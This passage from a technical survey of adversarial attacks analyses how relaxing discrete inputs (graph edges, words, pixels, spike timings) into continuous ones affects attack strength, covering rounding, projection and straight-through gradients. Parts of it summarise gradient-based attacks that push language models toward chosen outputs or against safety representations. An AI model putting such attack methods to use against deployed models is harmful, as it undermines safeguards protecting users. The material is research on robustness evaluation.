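Fractional edges can also mislead the search before any rounding. The gradient at a missing edge describes the effect of adding a link with a very small weight, not a full one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found edges for which the gradient predicted a lower loss but fully flipping the edge raised it. They compared their evolutionary search with PRBCD, an attack that applies the relaxation to a random block of possible edges at a time, and the results show how much this may matter. When attacking single nodes in a citation network with up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the evolutionary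 search on only two. The evolutionary search did better with budgets of two or more flips, but PRBCD did better with one.

The results for single nodes are stronger evidence against the relaxation than those for whole graphs, because both methods used the same type of loss. In the whole-graph attacks, the evolutionary search optimised accuracy directly while PRBCD used a differentiable substitute, so the choice of loss may explain some of the difference. Extra computation did not noticeably improve PRBCD's results either, even as the block grew from 500 possible edges to four million.

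### Gumbel-softmax sampling for text

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) aim to minimise the average loss of discrete texts, where a lower loss is better for the attacker. Random word choices have no useful gradient, so the researchers replace these choices with Gumbel-softmax samples, soft words that can come as close to discrete ones as the attacker likes.

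Each candidate word j has a score θⱼ. For every sample, the method adds random noise gⱼ to each score and computes the weights:

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution and can be generated as −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability that word j has the highest total is exactly exp(θⱼ)/Σᵥ exp(θᵥ). *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) proves this and shows that, as the temperature T approaches zero, the soft sample becomes the word with the highest total.

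Suppose two words have totals of 1.3 and 0.9 once the noise is added. The first word's weight is 0.51 at a temperature of 10, 0.60 at 1 and 0.98 at 0.1. As *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes, very high temperatures make all the weights equal, regardless of the scores.

The average loss of these samples is usually neither L(E[x]) nor E[L(x)]. With the same loss as before, 1 − |2x − 1|, and equal scores for the two options, the weight of one option at a temperature of 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average loss is 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the average loss falls to about 0.07. Both discrete choices have a loss of 0, so lowering the temperature reduces the error.

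But a low temperature also makes the gradient a weaker guide, because most samples are then so close to a single word that a small change to the scores hardly affects them. Attackers therefore often start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) used such a schedule to optimise text for a language model and was 33 times as fast as a standard discrete search. On a different task, in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), lowering the temperature too quickly severely reduced performance.

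Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a text sampled from the final probabilities may fail even after the search has minimised the soft loss. They therefore sample up to 100 texts and stop at the first one that the model misclassifies. This reduced BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%, so the soft loss was a useful guide in practice. However, the attack has no fixed limit on the number of changed words. Instead, it penalises unnatural text and departures from the original meaning, with weights that the attacker chooses, so the result is hard to compare with the worst case under a strict budget.

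Hou and colleagues include a budget and argue that relaxing the discrete constraints alone makes the problem inexact. At each step, their method draws 20 discrete texts from the current weights, runs the model on them and averages the resulting gradients. Without this sampling, the attack's success rate fell by between 6% and 14%. On film reviews, the full method fooled BERT 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the method of Guo and colleagues. During the search, the budget still limits only the average number of changes, because the method decides independently whether to change each word.

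Soft text can be useful without sampling if the aim is not to produce an attack. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) leaves out the Gumbel noise and measures how sensitive a model is to small shifts in the word weights. This describes the model near the original text, but replacing a word is a much larger change.

### Limiting how much the choices mix

A low temperature makes each sample nearly discrete, but the scores may still spread probability over many words, so different samples can give very different texts. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, control the mixture of words itself. Their method updates the word weights directly, without random noise, to find text that makes a language model more likely to produce a chosen output.

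After each gradient step, the method projects the weights at every position back onto the simplex. It subtracts the same amount from all of them and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. For example, (0.7, 0.5, 0.05) becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0). This projection often removes words from the mixture, whereas a softmax gives every word a positive weight.

A second projection limits the Gini index, which measures how mixed the weights are:

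G = 1 − Σⱼ wⱼ²

The index is 0 for a single word and reaches its maximum when all the weights are equal. For (0.6, 0.4), it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, the method moves the weights directly away from the even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), until they reach (0.8, 0.2). With more than two words, this move can make a weight negative, so the method may have to project onto the simplex again, and several rounds may pass before the index meets the limit. (The test in the published pseudocode appears to be the wrong way round. It would leave (0.6, 0.4) unchanged and turn (0.9, 0.1) into (0.8, 0.2), which increases the mixing.)

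The Gini index is closely related to the gap between the two kinds of loss. If someone draws a word using the weights as probabilities, G is the average squared distance between that discrete choice and the soft word. Suppose that the loss is smooth, so that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most K × d. Then

|L(E[x]) − E[L(x)]| ≤ K × G / 2

where G is the sum of the indices if the text has several positions and the attacker draws each word independently. Less mixing therefore guarantees a smaller difference, though the guarantee is weak if K is large, and it does not cover losses with sharp corners.

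For the example loss 1 − |2x − 1|, a Gini limit of 0.32 restricts x to at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. This lowers the highest soft loss from 1 to 0.4, but it also splits the feasible set in two, so the set is no longer convex. A search that takes small steps cannot cross from one discrete choice to the other. Geisler and colleagues reduce this problem by introducing the limit gradually and then repeatedly loosening and tightening it.

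Their results suggest that the Gini limit matters less than the choice of relaxation. On one model, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases within 60 seconds, compared with 40% for the method of Guo and colleagues, although both completed a similar number of steps per second. Adding the Gini limit reduced the average loss the attack minimises from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. In one example, the search narrowed the options from about 65,000 to ten per position but still sometimes needed many steps to find a better discrete text.

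### Why the relaxed value is not an upper bound

The relaxed problem includes every feasible discrete input, so its maximum is at least as high as the true worst case. If that maximum is 2, no discrete input scores above 2. But an attack that reaches a relaxed loss of 2 does not prove this unless 2 is the maximum of the relaxed problem.

Relaxing the discrete constraint usually does not make the attack easy to solve optimally, because making the feasible set convex does not make the loss concave. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes most of the difficulty of an edge attack to the whole-number constraint, but even after removing it, the paper uses a gradient method that finds only a local optimum. Networks built from logical formulas show that the relaxed problem can itself be NP-hard.

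The failure to solve the relaxed problem and the failure to get a discrete answer from it are separate errors. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that must choose a logical operation for each of their units. For an attack, the total shortfall is:

best discrete loss − final discrete loss = search error + projection loss − relaxation gap

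The search error is the difference between the relaxed maximum and the loss at the soft solution the attack found. The projection loss is the drop in loss when the attacker turns that soft solution into a discrete input. Two of the earlier examples show these errors separately. In the ring network, PGD stopped at the soft input (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0), which rounds to (1, 1, 0, 0).

| | Ring of four inputs | L(x) = 1 − \|2x − 1\| |
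|---|---|---|
| Best discrete loss | 4 | 0 |
| Best relaxed loss | 4 | 1 |
| Soft loss found | 2 | 1 |
| Loss after rounding | 2 | 0 |
| Search error | 2 | 0 |
| Projection loss | 0 | 1 |
| Relaxation gap | 0 | 1 |

Rounding does not weaken the attack on the ring, but the attack misses a discrete input that is twice as harmful, so its relaxed value of 2 is not an upper bound. In the other example, rounding removes the attack's entire effect, even though no better discrete input exists. The size of the projection loss therefore does not show how close the attack came to the discrete optimum.

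An attacker can measure the projection loss and, for smooth loss functions, can sometimes bound it in advance. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) derives such a bound for an attack that changes how many times each record appears in a dataset. The bound depends on the gradient at the soft solution and the distance to the rounded one. In general, it bounds only the loss from rounding the point the search reached, not the distance to the best discrete attack.

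Even the global optimum of a relaxed problem may not give a bound, because the relaxed problem may describe a different model. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* finds the exact optimum of a relaxed attack on node features, but only after replacing every ReLU with the identity function. The paper states that the result is an upper bound for the original network, but this is not true in general. For example, the output of a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) changes by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1, but replacing its ReLUs with the identity gives x − x, which is always 0.

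A relaxation gives an upper bound on the true loss if its objective is at least as high as that loss on every feasible input, and a solver finds the objective's global maximum or a proven upper limit on it. Some relaxations meet these conditions by design. One of them, in *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), came within 0.34% of the exact optimum in a test on very small images.

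## Turning soft solutions into feasible discrete inputs

A search on a relaxed problem ends with fractional scores, such as 0.7 for flipping one edge and 0.55 for flipping another. The attacker can only flip an edge or leave it alone, so the attack needs a rule for converting scores into a discrete input that stays within the budget. This conversion can weaken the attack or undo it. How much the attack weakens depends on the rule and on whether the search enforces the constraints throughout or only at the end.

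### Rounding, sampling and projection

Suppose the budget is two flips and the search ends with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.15 for four edges. The scores add up to 2, so they satisfy the relaxed budget. The attacker could convert them in several ways:

- Rounding replaces each score with the nearest whole number and ignores the other scores. It flips the first three edges, one more than the budget allows.
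- Sampling flips each edge with a probability equal to its score. About 30% of samples contain more than two flips, and the attacker has to discard them.
- Euclidean projection returns the member of a given set that is nearest in straight-line distance. The nearest graph with at most two flips is the one that flips the first two edges.
- Strict projection is any procedure whose output always obeys every constraint exactly. The output need not be the nearest feasible input.

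The result of a Euclidean projection depends on the set it projects onto. PGD on a relaxed problem projects onto the relaxed set, which contains fractional inputs, so it would leave these four scores unchanged. The projection keeps the search within its budget but does not produce a graph the attacker can use.

Sampling generates candidates that can be compared by the model's loss. Xu and colleagues, for example, keep the most harmful of their sampled graphs. This works well if most scores are close to 0 or 1. But if 20 edges each have a score of ½ and the budget is ten flips, a sample has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one particular set of ten flips and no others.

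### The top-B rule

When the budget is a tamper count of B, sorting finds the nearest discrete input. Leaving edge i alone contributes sᵢ² to the squared distance from the soft solution, and flipping it contributes (1 − sᵢ)². Flipping the edge therefore reduces the squared distance by

sᵢ² − (1 − sᵢ)² = 2sᵢ − 1

Flipping an edge with a higher score reduces the distance to the soft solution more, so flipping the B highest-scoring edges gives the nearest input with exactly B flips. If the attacker may also use fewer flips, the nearest input leaves every edge with a score below ½ unflipped, because flipping it would increase the distance.

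An exact projection can discard the whole attack. With a budget of two and scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the nearest feasible graph is the original one, at a squared distance of 0.30, compared with 0.90 for flipping the top two edges. Zhang and colleagues instead flip the B highest-scoring edges whatever their scores, which is usually more sensible for an attacker even though the result may be further from the soft solution.

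A similar rule works when each changed item can take a range of values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, project onto the set of images that differ from the original in at most k pixels and keep every pixel within its own limits. They first clip each pixel of the proposed image to its limits. For each pixel, they calculate how much closer the result would be to the proposed image with the clipped value than with the original one, and they change only the k pixels with the largest gains.

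Suppose k is 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A gradient step moves one pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. Clipping lowers the first to 1, so its gain is 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11. The second needs no clipping and gains 0.4² = 0.16, so the projection keeps the change to the second pixel, even though the first moved further.

All these rules measure how closely the discrete input resembles the soft solution, without using the model's loss. In the earlier example with a budget of two, flips A and B together raised the loss by 3.5, while C and D together raised it by 5. If the soft scores are 0.6 for A and B and 0.4 for C and D, the nearest feasible input uses A and B instead of the more harmful C and D.

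### Bisection for a total budget

When clipping alone would leave the total above the budget, Xu and colleagues' projection subtracts the same amount from every score before clipping. Squared distance grows faster for larger cuts, so if two scores that end up strictly between 0 and 1 had lost different amounts, evening out the cuts would bring the result closer to the original scores.

There is usually no simple formula for the amount to subtract, but bisection can find it. The total never rises as the amount grows, so bisection repeatedly tests the middle of the possible range and keeps the half that contains the answer. For scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and a budget of 1, clipping alone gives a total of 2.1, which is too high. Subtracting 1.2 from each score before clipping gives a total of 0, which is too low, so the right amount lies between 0 and 1.2.

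| Amount subtracted | Scores after clipping | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.7 | Subtract less |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.4 | Subtract more |
| 0.45 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.0 | Stop |

Most problems do not come out exactly after three tries, but 20 halvings narrow the range by a factor of about a million.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) applies the same idea to images, with a limit on the total change and a cap on the change to each colour value. Because changes may be positive or negative, the method reduces the size of each one by the same amount, found by bisection, and clips it to its limits.

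### Items that compete for a place

Sorting is enough when the only constraint is a limit on the number of tampered edges, because choosing one edge does not rule out another until the budget runs out. Under other constraints, one choice can rule out another even when budget remains. In the spike-timing attack of Yu and colleagues, each time bin on a pixel's timeline can hold only one spike, so two spikes cannot both be assigned to the same bin.

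Suppose spikes a and b can move to two free bins, with the following scores:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike a | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Spike b | 0.48 | 0.05 |

A greedy rule, which takes the largest score first, moves spike a to bin 1. Spike b then has to move to bin 2, for a total score of 0.55. Moving a to bin 2 and b to bin 1 gives 0.93. The greedy total is 0.38 lower because the rule ignores how little a's score drops if it moves to bin 2 instead.

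Yu and colleagues' strict projection uses this greedy rule: it sorts all possible moves by score, goes through the list once, and makes each move that the constraints still allow. The result is always feasible but may not have the highest total score. In a simple matching of spikes to free bins, the greedy total is at least half the best total, because each greedy move blocks at most two moves of the best assignment, and neither has a higher score. Standard algorithms for the assignment problem find the best total in polynomial time, but they take longer than a single pass through a sorted list.

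A higher total would not necessarily make a better attack. The scores come from a search on soft inputs, and adding them up ignores how the model responds to the two spikes together. If the model makes a mistake only when a comes before b, the assignment totaling 0.55 succeeds and the one totaling 0.93 fails.

Graph attacks have similar conflicts when both local and global budgets apply. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) treats this projection as a relaxed knapsack problem with several budgets and approximates it greedily, taking the largest scores until the budgets run out. For example, suppose four nodes form a row, with a budget of one changed edge per node and two for the whole graph. If the middle edge scores 0.6 and the outer two score 0.5 each, the greedy rule takes the middle edge. This uses up the budgets of both middle nodes and blocks the outer edges, which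 together score 1.0.

### Whole-number pixels

Even ordinary photographs are discrete, because an image file usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attacks work with real numbers, so they may raise a value from 120 to 120.8. If the software rounds down when saving the image, that change disappears.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 attack methods and concluded that 29 were vulnerable to this problem. They also tested 20 publicly available tools. Fourteen lost some of their successful attacks when the images were converted to whole numbers, and eight lost more than half.

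In the journal version, Bu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) also tried a different rounding method, which used the gradient to choose whether to round each colour value up or down so that rounding would help the attack. The table shows success rates on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | Real-valued images | Default rounding | Rounding guided by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 10% | 82% |
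| DeepFool | 100% | 23% | 36% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% | 97% |

Both kinds of rounding choose between the same two whole numbers for each colour value. The improvement for the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore shows that default rounding missed many successful whole-number images very close to the soft solution. Guided rounding also increased the mean squared change by a factor of about 1.9.

The attacks that lost the most successes on conversion tended to be those that look for the smallest successful change. They stop just past the point where the label changes, so a slight disturbance can undo the attack. An experiment with BIM, an attack much like PGD, supports this explanation. In one toolkit, BIM moved pixels in whole-number steps and kept its 100% success rate. Another toolkit's version moved each finished image back towards the original until it only just fooled the model, and it lost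 90% of its successes on conversion.

Even an exact solution to the continuous problem can fail when converted to a discrete input. In a demonstration on 100 MNIST images, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found real-valued adversarial examples for 42, but none remained adversarial after conversion to whole-number pixel values. Finding a real-valued attack does not show that a whole-number one exists, although a proof that no real-valued attack exists also rules out whole-number attacks, because whole-number images are a subset of real-valued ones.

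These figures describe the default settings of tools available at the time. The tools attacked different models, so the results are not a fair ranking of the attacks. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success on the whole-number images, which takes only one more run of the model per image.

### Enforcing the constraints at the end or throughout

A late conversion can also fail for reasons other than rounding. Shirian and colleagues studied attacks on continuous pixel values, so their results show the effect of a late constraint without any rounding. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, they limited the total change to an image to 4 and the change to each value to 16/255 (about 0.063). One version of each attack ignored the per-value limit during the search and clipped the finished change. The other projected the change onto both limits after every step.

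| Attack | Clipped at the end | Projected at every step |
|---|---|---|
| APGD (PGD with an adaptive step size) | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN (searches for the smallest change) | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Both versions had to satisfy the same constraints on the same 4,750 images. The difference arises because clipping frees part of the budget after the attack can no longer use it. For example, an attack that changes eight colour values by 0.5 each uses the whole budget of 4. Clipping each change to 0.063 reduces the total to about 0.5 and leaves the rest unused. An attack that respects the cap from the start can use the whole budget by changing more than 60 values by almost the full 0.063 each.

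A more careful projection at the end would not have helped, because clipping never increases the total change and so already gives the nearest image that satisfies both limits. Only the gradient steps after a projection move budget to other pixels, and a finished search has no steps left. FMN probably lost more than APGD because its finished images only just fool the model.

Enforcing a constraint early can even make the search easier. On one ImageNet model, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change that satisfies the cap is also permitted without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some changes that would have succeeded.

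Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for discrete inputs. One version of their attack searched with soft spike timings and applied the strict projection only at the end, while the other used the projected input throughout the search. On gesture recordings, using the projected input throughout raised the attack's success rate from 84.3% to 98.5% with a total-shift budget of 8,000 bins, and from 92.7% to 96.4% when each spike could move by only one bin.

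Repeated projection takes more time, however, and training a model requires a very large number of attacks. Yu and colleagues therefore return to soft timings and project only once when they generate attacks for training.

An attack can also search over soft inputs but test discrete ones along the way. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a search for the fewest edge flips that change a node's label. The search updates fractional edges with PGD and adjusts the budget based on whether the current attack succeeds. It converts the fractions to zeros and ones before each test, so an attack counts as a success only if the discrete input fools the model.

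### When rounding stops the search

Projecting onto a discrete set at every step can cause the opposite problem, because if the rounded value replaces the variable, the search loses every update that was too small to change the rounded value. An edge that is rounded back to 0 after each update starts every step from 0, so it never changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not round during the search.

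A separate continuous variable avoids this. The attack rounds a copy and leaves the variable itself alone, so small updates can add up. If every gradient step adds 0.2, the two methods compare as follows:

| Step | Variable replaced by its rounded value | Separate variable | Rounded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, then back to 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2, then back to 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, then back to 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

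The top-B rule can stall in a different way. If all scores start at 0, the projection sets B edges to 1 and the rest to 0 after even a small first update. From then on, another edge can replace a selected one only if a single update closes the gap of 1 between their scores. The attack may therefore keep its first B edges even if every later gradient points towards a different set.

Larger steps would get past the rounding threshold, but they could flip many edges at once, and the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes.

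Zhang and colleagues' attack uses unrestricted scores as separate variables, but progress can still be slow when the sigmoid's output is near 0 or 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 at an output of 0.01, so the same gradient with respect to the edge moves the score about 1/25 as far at the lower output.

With a separate variable, the attacker can also convert a copy of it to discrete values at any step, run the model on that copy, and record the most harmful feasible input so far without disturbing the search. Using the discrete copy to choose the next update is harder. When the variable moves from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the copy stays at 0, so its gradient with respect to the variable is zero and the attack needs a substitute gradient.

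## Straight-through gradients: searching with a discrete forward pass

The usual substitute is the straight-through estimator, which runs the model on the rounded input but computes the gradient as if the input had not been rounded. Every step therefore tests an input the attacker could use. The method takes little compute, but it can switch endlessly between inputs or settle on the wrong one.

### Replacing the slope of a step

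Suppose that a continuous variable w determines a binary input x, which is 1 if w is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A graph of x against w is flat on both sides of a single jump. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

L′(x) × (slope of x with respect to w)

The second factor is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the product is zero almost everywhere, however steep the loss is.

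The simplest straight-through rule replaces the second factor with 1, so each step adds η × L′(x) to w. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, trace this idea back to the perceptron, an early single-layer network. Other versions use the slope of a smooth function instead of 1. In their spike-timing attack, Yu and colleagues give the model the input

x_hat + (x_soft − stopgrad(x_soft))

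where x_hat is the strictly projected discrete input and x_soft is the soft one. The stopgrad function returns its argument unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and the model receives exactly x_hat. In the backward pass, x_hat and the stopgrad term contribute nothing, which leaves only x_soft. If the search adjusts a set of scores φ, the gradient is

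∇L(x_hat) × ∂x_soft/∂φ

The forward pass runs the model only on the discrete input, so the loss gradient is computed at that input. The backward pass then carries this gradient to the scores through the soft relaxation.

For example, take the loss L(x) = 4x(1 − x) + 0.5x, whose slope is 4.5 − 8x, and suppose a sigmoid gives x_soft = 0.6, which rounds to 1. The model receives 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The loss has a slope of −3.5 there, and the sigmoid's slope at an output of 0.6 is 0.24, so the straight-through gradient is −0.84. A search that ran the model on the soft input would use the loss slope at 0.6, which is −0.3, and get a gradient of −0.072.

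### A search that keeps leaving the best input

With this loss, the input 0 scores 0 and the input 1 scores 0.5, so the attacker wants to find 1. Suppose the search uses plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 and starts at w = 0.4. The slope is 4.5 at 0 and −3.5 at 1, so w rises by 0.225 whenever the input is 0 and falls by 0.175 whenever it is 1.

| Step | w | Input | Loss | Next change to w |
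|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | +0.225 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.175 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 | +0.225 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.175 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.175 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | +0.225 |

The search reaches the best input, 1, on its first step but soon leaves it. After 16 steps, w is back at 0.4 and the cycle repeats. The input equals 1 at nine of the 16 steps, so an attack that returned its final input could easily return 0.

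A smaller step size slows the switching but doesn't end it, because the straight-through gradient is either 4.5 or −3.5 no matter how close w is to the threshold. In ordinary gradient ascent on a smooth loss, the gradient shrinks as the search approaches a peak.

The attacker should therefore store the most harmful input found so far, which takes no extra runs of the model here. Yu and colleagues' published pseudocode returns only the final projected input, so it could discard a more harmful one found earlier.

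### A search that never finds the best input

Now let the loss be L(x) = 4x(x − 1) + 0.5x. The two discrete inputs score 0 and 0.5 as before, but the slope is −3.5 at 0 and 4.5 at 1. From w = 0.4, the search moves to 0.225, then 0.05, then −0.125, and continues downwards. The input stays at 0 throughout, so the search never evaluates 1, and storing the best input does not help.

A search that started at 0.5 or above would stay at 1, so the result depends only on the starting point. Using the loss slope at w itself would help for some starting points, such as w = 0.45, where the slope is +0.1. A search using that slope would climb to 1, while the straight-through search would go down.

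In a problem with many inputs, a change to another input may later reverse the slope for w. If w has fallen for 100 steps to −17.1, it needs 79 steps of +0.225 to get back above the threshold. Attackers can avoid this delay by keeping w within fixed limits.

Both searches go wrong because the slope describes only small changes. Going from 0 to 1 raises each loss by 0.5, but the slopes at 0 predict a rise of 4.5 for the first and a fall of 3.5 for the second.

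This error is the estimator's bias, which is easiest to measure when x is random. If x is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average loss rises by exactly L(1) − L(0) = 0.5 per unit of p. The average straight-through slope is (1 − p) × L′(0) + p × L′(1). At p = 0.4, this is 1.3 for the first loss and −0.3 for the second, so even the sign can be wrong. For a linear loss, the slope is the same everywhere, so the bias is zero.

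### When the search stops moving

Most theory about straight-through gradients comes from training networks whose weights can take only a few values, which saves memory and computation. In BinaryConnect, which Matthieu Courbariaux and colleagues introduced in 2015, every weight is −1 or 1. The method keeps a real-valued copy θ of each weight and updates θ at every step using the gradient computed at the binary weights, sign(θ). Because training minimises the loss while an attacker maximises it, a convex training problem corresponds to a concave attack problem.

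*ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) shows that, if the step sizes add up to infinity, BinaryConnect can stay at one set of binary weights forever only if every non-zero gradient pushes its weight further in the direction of the weight's current sign. For an attack with inputs of 0 and 1, the loss must not slope downwards at any input set to 1, or upwards at any input set to 0. Neither discrete input in the first example meets this condition, so the search never settles. Both do in the second example, so the search stays where it starts.

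Meeting the condition does not guarantee a high loss. If a model's loss were the sum of 20 copies of the second loss, each with its own input, all 1,048,576 discrete inputs would meet the condition, but only one would be optimal. The condition is also exactly what makes a corner of the box a stationary point of the relaxed problem, so where a straight-through search settles, PGD on the relaxed problem would stop too.

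Bai and colleagues also show that gradients at discrete points may not be enough to identify the best point. For example, a weight that must be −1 or 1 could have the loss |x + 0.5| − 0.5 or |x − 0.5| − 0.5. Both losses have a slope of −1 at x = −1 and of 1 at x = 1, but the first is lower at −1 and the second is lower at 1. A method that uses only these slopes behaves identically on both and must choose wrongly on one of them. BinaryConnect keeps switching between the two values, so storing the best point it visits would solve this particular pair.

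### Convergence results for binary weights

The convergence results need stronger assumptions, and they often concern something other than the best binary weights. Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect*, study a family of methods that includes BinaryConnect and adds a regulariser, a penalty that steers weights towards the permitted values. They prove that the average of the weights over all steps approaches the minimum of the loss plus the penalty if:

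- the loss and the penalty are both convex;
- the gradients are bounded;
- the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity.

A strict requirement that each weight be −1 or 1 is not convex, so this result does not cover it. In one of their examples with this requirement, the loss is w²/2 and the method converges to 0, which minimises the loss but is not a permitted weight.

The first attack example behaves in the same way. Its input is 1 in nine of every 16 steps, so it averages 0.5625, exactly where the relaxed loss peaks at about 1.27. The attacker cannot use this average as an input, and the best feasible loss is 0.5. Dockhorn and colleagues say that they do not necessarily aim to solve the discrete problem globally, but want binary weights that work nearly as well as unrestricted ones. That aim is reasonable for training, but it does not support a claim that an attack is optimal.

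Bai and colleagues propose a different method, ProxQuant, which computes the gradient at the real-valued weights and then pulls each weight part of the way towards −1 or 1. If the loss and the penalty are smooth, the method approaches a stationary point of their sum, which need not be binary or globally optimal. A version closer to the straight-through method computes gradients at the pulled weights but applies them to the original ones. They prove that this version can fail to approach a stationary point, because on the loss θ²/2 it can oscillate forever between two points that are not stationary.

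Better convergence theory does not always mean better results. When Bai and colleagues started from trained 20-layer networks, BinaryConnect changed the signs of about 37% of the weights and reached an average error of 9.5%, while ProxQuant changed 28% and reached 9.2%. BinaryConnect's signs kept changing until the researchers froze them. But when Dockhorn and colleagues trained a 20-layer network from random weights, BinaryConnect had an error of 12.5% and ProxQuant had 18.4%.

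Recent analyses mostly prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a solution. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes one such result, for averaged weights and a strongly convex, smooth loss. According to *CAGE* (2025), current guarantees include an error term that is proportional to the rounding error and does not vanish with more steps. *Q-MINO* (Li, 2026) modifies the straight-through update to reduce oscillation, and also proves convergence only to a neighbourhood. These guarantees are useful when the permitted values are close together, but when the only values are 0 and 1, rounding can move a coordinate by as much as 0.5, and the neighbourhood may include every feasible input.

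### Special cases with stronger guarantees

Jeong and colleagues prove that a straight-through method finds the global optimum for a two-layer network with binary weights and activations. The proof assumes that the training inputs are Gaussian and that a hidden network of the same form produced the labels. If the number of training examples is large enough compared with n², where n is the number of weights to learn, averaging the binary weights over many steps and rounding the result recovers the hidden network's weights exactly. With on the order of n⁴ examples, the search itself reaches those weights repeatedly. If the labels contain noise, it also keeps leaving them, with a probability of at least about one half.

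The proof works because, with enough Gaussian data, the straight-through gradient is nearly proportional to the difference between the current weights and the hidden ones. Following it leads towards the optimum from any starting point. The guarantee failed in experiments with other distributions, although normalising the data improved the results.

*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) describes another favourable case. For a sufficiently wide two-layer network with on-off activations, weights that start at zero and a particular loss function, the straight-through update is exactly a standard descent method on a convex loss. But that loss differs from the network's own, and the network's predictions reduce to those of a linear classifier. Ying notes that, in general, the straight-through gradient is not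 a gradient of the network's loss.

An attacker has no comparable guarantee. The model is already trained, its loss is generally not concave in the input, and no hidden solution makes the gradients point towards the worst case. Averaging over steps does not help, since the average of several feasible inputs is usually not feasible. The attacker can still use the same technique of letting small updates build up in a continuous variable, which avoids the stall caused by rounding the variable itself.

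### Choosing pixels with a binary mask

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, apply this idea to images in which the attacker may change at most k pixels, each by any amount that leaves a valid colour. They write the change as p × m, where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and m is a mask of zeros and ones that selects the pixels to change. Each step works as follows:

1. Every pixel has a continuous score, which passes through a sigmoid. The k highest results become 1 in the mask and the rest become 0.
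2. The model runs on the image with only the selected pixels changed.
3. The attack updates the scores with a straight-through gradient, which ignores the top-k selection but includes the sigmoid's slope.
4. It updates the colours in p by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. If the attack succeeds, it stops. If the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, it replaces the scores with new random ones.

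The attack stops at its first success, so it cannot oscillate away from it. Random restarts let the attack escape masks where the scores no longer change the selection.

The colour update has two versions. The projected gradient multiplies the loss gradient by the binary mask, so only the k selected pixels change colour. The unprojected gradient multiplies it by the sigmoid's output instead, so every pixel can change. Both versions take the loss gradient at the same image, with the binary mask applied. Because the update uses only the gradient's signs and the sigmoid's output is always positive, the size of that output has no effect on the colours, and the versions differ only in whether the unselected pixels also change.

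Suppose k is 1 and the first of two pixels is selected. The projected version updates only the first pixel's colour. If the second pixel later replaces the first, it starts with an old colour, which may make the swap look worse than it is. The unprojected version also updates the second pixel's colour before it is selected, but it uses gradients computed on images in which that pixel was unchanged. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at refining a selection and the unprojected one as better at exploring.

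### Projected and unprojected gradients compared

Zhong and Liu tested both versions on CIFAR10 with a limit of 20 pixels out of 1,024. They also ran Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. The table shows the accuracy of six of their models, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The last column counts an image as correct only if all three attacks failed on it.

| Changes the model was trained to resist | No attack | Projected | Unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three |
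|---|---|---|---|---|---|
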